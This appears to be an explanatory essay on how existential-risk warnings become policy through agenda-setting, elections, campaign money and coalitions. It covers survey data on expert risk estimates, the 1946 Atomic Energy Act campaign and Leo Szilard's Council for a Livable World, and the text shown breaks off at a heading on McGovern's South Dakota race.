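# How warnings of existential risk become policy through elections, money and coalitions

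## The route from a scientific warning to a law

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pathogens, a very large asteroid and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Global catastrophic risk is a broader term for any risk of harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity would recover. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited a 2008 collection of essays on the subject, suggested that ten million deaths would clearly count as a global catastrophe and that ten thousand would not. Covid-19 was a global catastrophe by that standard, although it never threatened humanity with extinction.

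Scientists have warned of existential risks since 1945. They can publish, testify and sign open letters, but only people in office can make rules that bind a company or an army. Those people answer to voters, parties and donors, who are mostly concerned with other issues.

### From finding to statute

A warning starts as a finding, for example that a certain kind of laboratory work could set off a pandemic. Someone then has to turn it into a proposal definite enough to vote on, such as "No federal money for these experiments without this board's approval" rather than "Dangerous research needs oversight." The proposal also needs a sponsor in Congress, because only members can introduce bills. They introduce well over ten thousand in each two-year Congress, and a few percent become law.

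A bill then normally goes to a committee, whose chair can leave it off the schedule. The House of Representatives and the Senate must pass it in identical words, and in the Senate most bills need 60 of 100 members to end debate. The president can veto it, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Political scientists call each of these a veto point, a stage at which one body or person can stop a law. A British government with a solid majority in the House of Commons faces far fewer of them, so it can keep its promises more easily and is less able to blame procedure when it breaks them.

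A statute still needs enforcement, which requires an agency with staff, annual funding, and penalties large enough to matter to companies. It also has to survive later governments, which can repeal it, cut its funding or appoint officials who don't enforce it. Congress can displace a state law with a federal one, which is called preemption. An executive order, which a president issues without Congress, is the quickest instrument to obtain but also the quickest to lose, since a successor can revoke it on their first day in office.

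John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is the standard account of why some proposals get through while others, no worse, wait for decades. Kingdon, a political scientist, conducted 247 interviews in the late 1970s with people in and around US health and transport policy, and came to doubt that governments take up problems in order of importance. He described three streams that run largely separately. In the problem stream, officials notice that something is wrong because a statistic changes, a programme fails or a disaster happens. In the policy stream, specialists draft solutions, criticise each other's and keep the workable ones in circulation, often for years before anybody in power asks for them. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from organised interests and changes of government.

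A policy window is the short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Some windows open on a timetable, after an election or when an old law expires, and others open after a crash. Kingdon gave much of the credit for using them to "policy entrepreneurs", people who have spent years on a proposal and who attach it to whatever problem has just caught attention. Because windows close quickly, the proposal has to be drafted before one opens.

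The model is weak at prediction because almost any law that passed can be retold afterwards as three streams meeting, and it's hard to identify an open window that nobody used. It also fits existential risk awkwardly. Floods recur, and each one reopens the argument about levees, but human extinction could happen only once. Campaigners therefore have to rely on near misses and lesser disasters, and their opponents can always reply that the lesser disaster was a different thing.

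### What experts can settle, and what they can't

Experts can establish that a danger exists and, with more difficulty, how likely it is, but they cannot settle how much a society should give up to reduce it. Suppose every specialist agreed that a catastrophe had a one in a thousand chance of happening each year and would kill eight million people, and that a programme would halve the chance. The programme would save an average of 4,000 lives a year. It would be worth up to $40 billion a year if a life is valued at $10 million, a little below the figure US regulators now use, but only up to $4 billion at $1 million a life. Experts cannot determine by measurement which valuation is right, who should pay, or how to weigh a definite expense now against possible harm to people not yet born.

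So two people can accept an expert consensus (broad agreement among specialists about a danger) and still oppose each other on policy without either being confused. Specialists also agree much more about some dangers than others. Only the AI row below is based on a survey; the other rows are rough readings of large literatures.

| Danger | Agreement that it is real | Agreement on how likely the worst is |
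|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Near-total | High: astronomers compute orbits and date craters |
| Climate change | Near-total on human-caused warming | Fair for the range of warming, low for collapse or extinction |
| Pandemics | Near-total | Fair for natural outbreaks, low for engineered ones |
| Nuclear war | Near-total | Low: no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so there is no rate to count |
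| AI | Divided | Low: researchers' median is 5%, their mean 16.2% |

The AI figures come from Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The mean is three times the median because some respondents gave very high numbers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). All of them answered before any of today's leading AI systems existed, so the numbers may have changed a good deal.

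Estimates also depend on who is asked. People who came to a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% before it started. This reflects who attends such events, and nobody should present it as expert opinion. Debate does not reliably close the gap between groups. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-range questions, debate extinction risks for months. The specialists finished with a median estimate of 3% for AI causing extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters with 0.38%. For nuclear war the figures were 0.55% and 0.074%, about the same ratio.

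### What an election proves

If experts can't settle the question of cost, voters are the obvious people to decide it. A candidate who promises a policy and wins will usually claim an electoral mandate, meaning that the result authorises the policy. The Yale political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency* (1988) that American presidents have almost never had grounds for this claim.

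Dahl granted that an election gives the winner legal authority and shows which candidate a plurality preferred. Supporters of the theory of the mandate also claim that a majority preferred the winner because of the winner's policies and wants those policies carried out. They conclude that Congress should give way when it disagrees with the president. But a ballot records which candidate a voter chose, not why. If the claim about voters' reasons is false, the argument that Congress should give way fails too.

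Surveys can recover some of voters' reasons, as the political scientist Stanley Kelley pointed out, and Dahl accepted that a well-founded claim to a mandate was possible in principle. But winners announce what the voters meant the next morning, and survey analysis can take years: researchers first used scientific surveys for an extended analysis of a presidential election in 1940, and they published it in 1948. Kelley found little support for such claims in the landslides of 1964 and 1972, when no more than 21% of respondents cited any one of the winners' major policies as a reason to like Lyndon Johnson, Richard Nixon or their parties. Ronald Reagan's supporters claimed a mandate in 1980, when he won 50.9% of the vote, much of it cast against Jimmy Carter. He won by a landslide in 1984, but Democratic candidates won 52% of the popular vote for the House on the same day.

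Dahl argues that an election victory gives a president the right and the opportunity to try to get a policy adopted by constitutional means. Members of Congress have the same right. This account may understate how much appearances matter, because legislators do change their behaviour, at least for a while, after elections that look like mandates. Even a baseless claim to a mandate can therefore change how they vote.

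A further problem would remain even if the winner were honest. Moisei Ostrogorski, a Russian who studied political parties, complained at the start of the twentieth century that parties force voters to accept opinions in bundles. In 1976 Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt turned this complaint into a paradox and named it after him. In a simple example, there are five voters, two parties and three issues, and each voter backs the party that shares their view on more of the issues.

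| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Result | Y wins 3–2 | Y wins 3–2 | Y wins 3–2 | **X wins 3–2** |

Party X takes office even though a majority of voters opposes it on every issue. Each of X's voters disagrees with the party on one issue, a different one for each voter, while Y's voters agree with their party on every issue. Nine of the fifteen opinions in the table favour Y.

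The example assumes that voters weigh the three issues equally, but they may not. Salience is how much an issue weighs in a person's vote, whichever side the person takes. If voter 1 cared only about issue 3, that voter would switch and Y would win. Few people give a remote catastrophe that much weight, so when a candidate promises to prevent one, the election result may not show much about what voters think of the promise.

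### Whether voters reward prevention

Officeholders have a narrower interest in elections than theorists do. They want to know what gets them re-elected. On that question the best-known evidence is discouraging. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched federal disaster spending to votes in American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They distinguished relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control, and estimated this equation:

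vote share of the president's party = β₁·damage + β₂·ln(1 + relief per head) + β₃·ln(1 + preparedness per head) + β₄·previous vote share + county effect + year effect

With county and year effects included, the estimates come, roughly, from a county's departures from its own normal pattern, after allowing for the national swing. The coefficient on relief was 0.454, clearly different from zero. A rise in relief from $1 to $10 a head corresponds to a gain of 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points. Relief gained one vote for every $27,000 spent. The coefficient on preparedness was −0.136, with a standard error of 0.104, so it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

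Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 over its lifetime, after discounting. Yet the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. When they split relief spending by type, they found that voters rewarded only direct payments to individuals, and not preparedness or relief for collective purposes such as clearing debris.

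This evidence is observational, and officials choose where relief goes. For instance, counties that had supported the president's party got more of it. The authors controlled for past votes and ran several other checks, but something else may also have changed in a county that suddenly received a lot of federal money.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), the main reply, accepts the voting pattern but disputes what it means, noting that Healy and Malhotra never measured what voters wanted. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the reverse. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also favored prevention, and a follow-up survey of 2,104 people in 2023 again found a strong preference for it. Respondents also rated imaginary governors and were told that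 any extra spending had meant higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

Referendum results offer some support. Gilens and colleagues found eleven disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures had referred to voters at general elections since 1990. Voters passed nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums, but one more defeat would have erased the difference. Legislatures also tend to hold these votes when they expect to win. The survey samples were not drawn at random from the population, though the researchers weighted them.

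The two sets of results are more compatible than their titles suggest. The respondents who rewarded an imaginary governor for prevention had just read what the governor had done, but real voters seldom read about such work because a levee that holds doesn't make the news. Gilens and colleagues suspect the same, and add that officials underestimate the public's interest and so don't publicize their efforts. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says a backlash is unlikely if a project is bipartisan, isn't wasteful, and comes with an explanation, though these conditions are fairly demanding.

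Later evidence from other countries is mixed. French mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020 got no electoral reward for preparing their towns. *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, by Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez, offers contrary evidence from a Mexico City programme that helped households withstand water shortages, a protection people could see in their own homes. All of this research concerns familiar dangers such as floods, so it's an open question whether the 69% would hold for something that has never happened.

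### The rules on American campaign money

Advocates who can't count on voters to notice prevention can try to get sympathetic people elected. US law on campaign money centres on a distinction the Supreme Court drew in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Congress may limit what people give to candidates, because a large gift might buy a favour, but not what they spend on their own to influence an election, which the Court treated as speech.

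The limits on gifts to federal candidates are low. For the 2026 elections, an individual may give a candidate $3,500 for the primary, in which a party's voters choose its candidate, and another $3,500 for the general election. Companies and unions may not give to federal candidates from their own funds. They can set up a political action committee, or PAC, which collects voluntary gifts of up to $5,000 a year from each person and may typically give each candidate up to $5,000 per election. State races have their own rules, and some are much looser.

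Two rulings in 2010 allowed more money into elections. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that companies and unions may spend without limit on elections if they act independently of the candidates. The majority reasoned that independent spending does not corrupt, and that influence over politicians or access to them is not in itself corruption. Two months later, a federal appeals court applied this reasoning in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, holding that Congress may not cap gifts to groups that do only independent spending, because those gifts can't corrupt either.

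The result was the super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited money but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Campaigns can still share footage and talking points with these groups by posting them online for anyone to use, and since 2024 the Federal Election Commission has let outside groups coordinate door-to-door canvassing with candidates.

Super PACs must publicly disclose their donors, though gifts made in the last weeks before a vote may be disclosed only after it. A donor who prefers privacy can give to a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit named after a section of the tax code. It doesn't have to name its donors publicly, and it may lobby without limit and do some election work, provided this isn't its main activity. It can also give to a super PAC, whose filings will then list the non-profit instead of the original donor.

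Defenders of this system say it lets newcomers with an unfashionable cause reach voters without a party's support. Critics reply that newcomers with enough money to do this are rarely typical citizens. Both descriptions fit some people who worry about existential risk.

### What the money buys

Most of the money goes on persuasion, and in general elections persuasion hardly works. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments in which campaigns had mailed, phoned, visited or advertised to some voters and not to others, and added nine of their own on canvassing. In the existing studies, contact within two months of a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. The most optimistic figure the data allow is one in 175.

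Kalla and Broockman suggest that another message adds nothing by the autumn because voters have a party label to go by and have heard both sides. Rival campaigns cancelling each other out can't explain the result, since an opponent doesn't know which voters an experimenter picked and so can't respond only to them. Saturation, where voters have had so much campaign contact that more has no effect, also seems unlikely, because the nine new studies used face-to-face conversations and most of the voters in them had met no other canvasser. Kalla and Broockman had less evidence on television and online advertising.

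Early contact from a campaign often shifts opinion by a few points when researchers measure it immediately, but the shift is gone by election day. Some campaigns can find persuadable voters by running early experiments and then focusing on the kinds of people who responded. In a brief on the same research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) reported that this method gained Working America, the canvassing organisation they studied, 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state than targeting by polls and intuition. The method takes money and skill, and it doesn't work in every race.

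Ballot measures and primaries also lack party labels. The average persuasive effect was 3.2 points on ballot measures and 4.5 points in primaries. There are so few studies of primaries that the plausible range runs from −1.4 to 10.4, so it is less certain that primary voters can be persuaded. Later survey experiments on professionally made advertisements also found small average effects, though it is common for an advertisement to be 50% more persuasive than average.

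A legislator who fears an expensive attack campaign may change position before anyone books an advertisement, and none of this evidence measures that effect. Kalla and Broockman say explicitly that their findings do not cover candidates' positions or turnout.

Donations can get donors a meeting with a legislator more reliably than they get the legislator's vote. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed 191 House members of one party, asking them to meet in their districts with about a dozen of its supporters, all of whom had given to political campaigns. The emails were identical except that those sent to a randomly chosen third of the offices described the visitors as donors, while the rest described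 them as constituents.

Donors were no more likely than constituents to get a meeting; 51.6% of offices granted one to donors and 56.7% to constituents. But donors met more senior people. The member of Congress or the chief of staff attended in 12.5% of the offices that knew about the donations (eight of 64) and 2.4% of the others (three of 127). These counts are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. The emails did not claim that anyone had donated to that particular member, and large donors with personal ties presumably do better.

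Only nine members signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportion across the two groups, which is too few to show whether the meetings had any effect. A later experiment with public-records requests to local governments in five states found no favouritism toward donors, but answering such a request is a clerical duty that doesn't take up a politician's time.

Primaries are therefore the natural place for a funder with a single cause to spend. In 2026, super PACs with money from AI companies and investors spent in them on both sides of the argument over AI regulation. But shifting the vote by a few points changes the result only in a close race. Carrick Flynn, who ran on pandemic prevention in a 2022 Oregon primary with more than $10 million of super PAC support, lost by a wide margin.

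## The atomic scientists and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The first scientists to lobby Congress about an existential risk had built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project, the US Army's secret wartime programme. They had no campaign fund and backed no candidates, but within a year of Hiroshima they helped to stop one bill and pass another, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

The atomic scientists' earliest warning came before Hiroshima and did not change the decision to use the bomb. In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, wrote the *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), known as the Franck Report. They argued that the United States could keep the bomb to itself for only a few years, because scientists abroad already knew the physics, and that an arms race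 was certain without effective international control. They believed a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that such control required, so they proposed demonstrating the bomb on uninhabited ground first. Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. Nine days later the Interim Committee, which advised President Harry Truman on the bomb, reaffirmed that it saw no alternative to using it.

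The report stayed secret until 1946. Manhattan Project officials cut or reworded several sentences before the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it that May, according to Nuclear Secrecy, a blog on the history of the bomb.

### From the laboratories to Washington

After the war, scientists could admit what they had been working on. About 60 of them met on 20 August 1945 at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Ten days later, about 500 came to a second meeting and founded an association. Its chairman was William Higinbotham, who had designed a timing circuit for the first nuclear test. His daughter compiled his recollections in *Who was Willy Higinbotham?* (Schletter, 2015). He recalled that the scientists settled on the message that there was no secret, because scientists anywhere could work out how to make a bomb now that they knew it was possible, that no defence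 could prevent great devastation, and that there had to be "world control".

Edward Teller, later the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, refused to endorse world control because it was a political conclusion, not a technical one. Higinbotham heard afterwards that Leo Szilard, who helped write the Franck Report, had answered that you don't shout "fire" in a crowded theatre without telling people where the exits are. Teller was right that physics could not show whether Stalin would keep a treaty, but Szilard understood better that legislators need a proposal.

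Similar groups formed at Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium. Drueding (2004), in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, recounts that they kept quiet in public for two months at the War Department's request. They began speaking out on 3 October, when the department released its bill on atomic energy. By the end of the month, people from every major project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon admitted scientists from other fields and became the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

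Only six of the 23 delegates at its Washington office that November were 35 or older. The heads of the wartime laboratories, including J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, already had influence with the government and stayed out.

### Stopping the May-Johnson bill

Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored the War Department's bill, known as the May-Johnson bill. It provided for a part-time commission of nine members, who could include serving officers, with power over all forms of atomic energy. Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge believed this would keep research under the army in peacetime. They also resented the penalties for security violations, which the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives as ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Even Vannevar Bush, who had directed the government's wartime research, told the Interim Committee that the draft's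 censorship provisions were too broad.

Bush and Oppenheimer nevertheless supported the bill in public, for reasonable motives. The army's authority over the project was a wartime arrangement, and staff were leaving while Congress decided what should replace it. Bush also thought that an unsettled world required a strong United States, and that domestic control of atomic energy could not wait for an international agreement.

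May's House committee allowed one day of hearings. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Szilard and fellow scientists Edward Condon and Harold Urey called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". Scientists wrote to Congress and gave interviews, and some talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reports that the committee was "flooded" with their protests and began to overhaul the bill.

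In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, delayed the bill with a procedural manoeuvre. He wanted a special committee of both houses to handle the subject, and was not acting only on the scientists' behalf. The White House also had doubts, partly because its staff disliked a part-time commission so independent of the president. Truman withdrew his support before the end of the year.

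The scientists' main achievement that autumn was therefore to delay the bill. They could not have defeated it in a vote, but they made it controversial enough to give people with power over it a reason to pause and examine it.

### McMahon's bill and the military's place in it

On 22 October the Senate set up its own special committee of 11 members instead of Vandenberg's joint committee. Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, became its chairman. The senators knew almost no nuclear physics, and the scientists offered to teach them. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) describes meetings with senators three times a week. The Chicago group had also enlisted a law professor, Edward Levi, who, according to the Nuclear Museum, objected to the government deciding by statute how research could best be done.

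On 20 December McMahon introduced a rival bill, S. 1717, which would put five full-time civilians in charge of atomic energy and let basic scientific information circulate freely. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, objected to its weak security provisions and the small role it left for the military. He also thought more eminent people would serve if the job were part-time. Truman sided with McMahon and called for a civilian commission in a letter of 1 February 1946 (Truman Library, 1946).

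That month news broke that Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy ring interested in atomic research, and the mood in the committee changed. In March the committee adopted an amendment from Vandenberg creating a military board with the right to review whatever the board thought relevant to "the common defense and security", which could include almost anything about atomic energy.

Opposing it took more people than the FAS had. Its Washington office had one secretary, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* puts its membership at still just under 2,500 in 1948. Few members of Congress represented many nuclear physicists, but all of them represented churchgoers and most represented trade unionists. The scientists reached these voters through the National Committee on Atomic Information, which explained atomic energy in plain language using the press, radio and a bureau of speakers.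 According to the Library of Congress, which holds the committee's records, the organisations connected with it included both national union federations, the Federal Council of Churches, the League of Women Voters and the National Council of Jewish Women.

Members of such groups could write to Congress as constituents. According to the American Institute of Physics' *U.S. Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy records, 1945-1946*, most of the correspondence in the special committee's archive consists of unsolicited views from individuals and organisations. Money was scarcer, and the Act was already law by October 1946, when a fundraiser offered to seek $1,000,000 for the Emergency Committee, which Albert Einstein chaired. The UC San Diego Library's *Memorandum to the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists* (1946) records the offer.

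After the protests, Vandenberg accepted narrower wording that confined the military board to "military applications". The Senate passed the bill on 1 June. The House added a seat for a military officer on the commission and passed its version on 20 July by 265 votes to 79. TIME reported that the senators, led by Vandenberg, rejected the military seat and that the House backed down. Truman signed the Act on 1 August.

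### What Congress enacted

| | May-Johnson bill | McMahon bill as introduced | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nine part-time commissioners, officers eligible | Five full-time civilians | Five full-time civilians |
| Military role | Officers could hold the top posts | Small | Liaison committee; an officer heads the weapons division |
| Secrecy | Strict, with up to ten years in prison for violations | Basic science circulates freely | Broad "restricted data", with penalties up to death |
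| Research | Under the commission's control, with limited non-profit work | Independent research encouraged | Independent research encouraged, using government-owned material |

The scientists won more on control than on any other issue. The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) gave the new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium from which bombs are made, and let it build weapons only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year. The liaison committee could object to the commission's decisions but not overrule them. It had to persuade the secretary of war or of the navy to take the matter to the president for a final decision.

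The scientists did fairly well on research. Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to support work by universities and private bodies and to distribute enough material for "widespread independent research". Nine civilians would advise it on scientific questions.

The scientists lost on secrecy. The act classed all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power as "restricted data", whatever its source, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. Anyone who disclosed such data with intent to injure the United States could be executed if a jury recommended it. Anyone who lacked that intent but had reason to believe that the disclosure would harm the country faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The scientists had objected to the same prison term in the May-Johnson bill, which set the fine at $100,000. The commission could not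 hire anyone, except in an emergency, until the FBI had reported on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty".

Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied in Washington, told the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, that "the bill is terrible but not as bad as it might have been" (*Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*).

The secrecy clauses followed from the scientists' failure to convince Congress that there was no secret to keep. According to TIME's *The Congress*, the senators agreed from the start that the country should keep the secret of the bomb, and disagreed only over whether civilians or soldiers should guard it. Groves had predicted that the Soviet Union would need 15 years to build a bomb, while the Los Alamos scientists had said that another country would need only a few. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.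 But the claim that there was no secret was also too strong. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet agents, and Soviet engineers copied it, which probably saved them a year or two.

### The failure of international control

Most of the scientists cared less about domestic law than about an international agreement to prevent an arms race. The Act left room for one by providing that any later treaty would override conflicting provisions. But it also forbade exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The ban applied even to Britain, a partner in the wartime project.

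In March 1946 the State Department published a plan that the scientists liked, the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It was named after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency. Oppenheimer did much of the thinking behind it. The report's premise was that inspectors alone could not enforce a ban on atomic bombs, because the same mines and plants serve both reactors and bombs. An international authority would therefore own or manage all the dangerous stages, from uranium mining to plutonium production, and leave only safer work to nations. It would spread its plants across many countries. If a government seized the plants on its soil, other countries would have clear warning and perhaps a year or more to respond before that government had bombs.

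Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. The version he presented on 14 June 1946 added punishments for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy atomic weapons, then settle how to enforce the ban, with the veto intact. In July the US military exploded two more bombs, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

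On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Some historians blame Baruch for terms that Moscow was bound to refuse. Others doubt that any terms would have worked, since in August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he would not have let foreigners manage Soviet mines. The second view seems more likely, though Baruch's additions made refusal easier to justify.

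Drueding writes that the scientists wanted international control more than any other goal, but had the least understanding of how to pursue it. They lobbied the American public, but international control also required the agreement of Stalin, who did not depend on American voters.

### How much the scientists changed

The FAS says it was instrumental in passing the Act, and independent writers have given the scientists nearly as much credit. *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a Physics World review of a history by Jessica Wang, describes civilian control as the high point of the scientists' influence in these years. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, an archive of documents on presidential authority over nuclear weapons, is more qualified. It says the framework established civilian control, but late changes defeated some of the scientists' aims.

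Without the scientists, the May-Johnson bill would probably have passed in something like its original form. May had planned to get it through the House in days, and nobody else was organising against it in October 1945. There is still a case for giving the scientists less credit, because Vandenberg and Truman had their own reasons for abandoning the bill, and Vandenberg kept the officer off the commission in July. The May-Johnson commission would also have had civilian members, so describing the choice as "civilian or military" partly exaggerated the difference.

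Under Truman the civilian commission kept almost the whole stockpile, but from Dwight Eisenhower's presidency onward the armed forces took over nearly every weapon. The transfer needed no new law because the 1946 Act already let a president order the commission to hand weapons over. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, but a civilian department still oversees the design and production of American warheads.

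The scientists achieved this much without votes or campaign money because conditions were unusually favorable. They had knowledge that senators urgently wanted, and they had a bill ready when support for the government's bill collapsed. No private nuclear industry existed to spend money against them. Congress was also deciding who should run something the government already owned, so voters had to give up almost nothing, and no candidate had to defend the decision at an election before it became law.

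These advantages soon faded. Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1946, and the Senate did not confirm Lilienthal, Truman's choice to chair the commission, until April 1947, by 50 votes to 31. A year later Louis Ridenour, a physicist who had campaigned for McMahon's bill, complained to him that the commission was reluctant to do anything "unpalatable to ultraconservative members of the Congress or of the armed forces", according to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*. Scientists with left-wing associations began to lose their security clearances and, as a result, their work. Condon spent years under suspicion from the House Committee on Un-American Activities, which never proved anything against him. By 1950, according to Drueding, political and financial troubles had essentially shut the movement down.

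In old age, Higinbotham thought he had spent much of his effort "talking to the already converted". Szilard eventually concluded that scientists needed campaign money as well as arguments, and started a fund for Senate candidates.

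## Leo Szilard's fund for Senate candidates

Leo Szilard's fund, the Council for a Livable World, began work in 1962 and still raises money for congressional candidates who support nuclear arms control. Szilard proposed it in a speech he gave first at Harvard in November 1961 and then at eight other colleges. In *Are We on the Road to War?*, Szilard (1962) thought the chances of getting through the next ten years without war were slim, but that a dedicated minority might improve them.

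Szilard argued that Americans could not influence the Soviet government, so they had to change their own government's behaviour and hope that Moscow would respond. Some people in Washington already understood the danger, but those in the Kennedy administration were too busy with each day's crisis to plan ahead, and members of Congress would give him a lucid analysis in private and then add that they couldn't say it in public. Szilard first thought of bringing scientists and scholars to talk to them, much as the scientists' lobby had done in 1945. He concluded that such visitors would be heard politely but have little influence unless they could deliver votes. Their supporters might make up a few percent of the electorate, too few to matter much. But if the same people also gave heavily to campaigns, they could form "the most powerful lobby that ever hit Washington".

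Members would promise to vote in every federal election solely on war and peace, and to give 2% of their income each year to candidates. They would make out their cheques to the candidates but post them to the Council, which would forward them and keep a tally. Federal law capped a gift to a candidate at $5,000, but because the Council never owned the money, it could steer several times that sum to one candidate, a practice campaigners now call bundling.

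Szilard warned against using the money crudely, because people in Washington "do not want to be bribed or blackmailed". He said a regular donor could count on a senator to listen, but only while the donor talked sense. If members of Congress could not be convinced, the movement would find better candidates to replace them.

Szilard soon stopped counting on votes. In his fundraising memoranda of 1963, he concluded that reason and "substantial campaign contributions" together might be enough. The change was realistic, since the 20,000 supporters he then hoped for would have averaged only 400 per state.

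### What a treaty vote cost

A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block one if all 100 attend. Every state has two senators, whatever its population. *Leo Szilard and the Founding of Council for a Livable World* (Lanouette and Grufman, 2012) says this led Szilard to the thinly populated western states, where campaigns were cheap and the winner's vote on a treaty counted as much as a New York senator's. Senators also serve for six years and House members for two, so donors would not have to pay as often.

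The Council put the cost of a Senate campaign at between $1 million and $2.5 million, and at about $300,000 in a small state, in a 1968 draft brochure kept among Szilard's papers. The table shows what these costs meant for a donor.

| | Small state | Large state |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one campaign | $300,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Cost per year of a six-year term | $50,000 | $417,000 |
| Share of the campaign that $20,000 would cover | 6.7% | 0.8% |

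A Senate seat, with its vote on treaties, therefore cost about an eighth as much to win in a small state as in the most expensive states. No donor had to pay for a whole campaign, and the best-funded candidate can lose.

The same prices helped a treaty's opponents even more. The 17 least populous states had about 12 million people at the 1960 census, less than 7% of the country, but elected 34 senators. At $300,000 a seat, funding every winning campaign in those states would have cost about $10 million over six years, and the winners could have blocked any treaty. Supporters would have needed those 34 seats and 33 more in larger states, at $1 million or more each, for a total above $43 million. Szilard's method made sense for adding a few votes when a treaty was already close to passing, but it was not a cheap way to build a two-thirds majority from nothing.

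### The pledges and the accounts

Szilard wanted to find 25,000 people willing to give 2% of their income before he set up the lobby. He reckoned 150,000 members would bring in about $20 million a year, or about $133 each. By late February 1962 he had about 400 firm pledges, worth perhaps $53,000 a year at that rate. He guessed the number of pledges would slowly rise to between 1,000 and 2,000 if he did nothing more.

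Szilard went ahead anyway, and in June 1962 a group of scientists elected a board that included the film director Arthur Penn and the president of a farmers' union. The organisation was first called the Council for Abolishing War and changed its name that December, according to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Council for a Livable World*. Szilard lowered the number of supporters he said he needed to 10,000 and then to 5,000. Lanouette and Grufman report his joke that threatening to withhold a donation works as well on a congressman as promising one, which is hard to reconcile with his warning about blackmail.

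Finding donors by mail was slow. In March 1963 the Council tested appeals on the mailing lists of scientific societies, magazines and political groups. After three weeks it had spent $1,900 and received $3,067, including $11 from readers of *The New Republic*, a liberal magazine.

The Council's audited accounts show that it took in $91,766 in its first seven months and spent $48,857, mostly on staff, printing, travel and other running costs. It finished the year with $42,909. These figures exclude the cheques that supporters wrote to candidates. The Council forwarded more than $20,000 of these to George McGovern in South Dakota, more than $10,000 to Senator Joseph Clark in Pennsylvania and more than $4,000 to Senator Wayne Morse in Oregon.

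### McGovern's race in South Dakota

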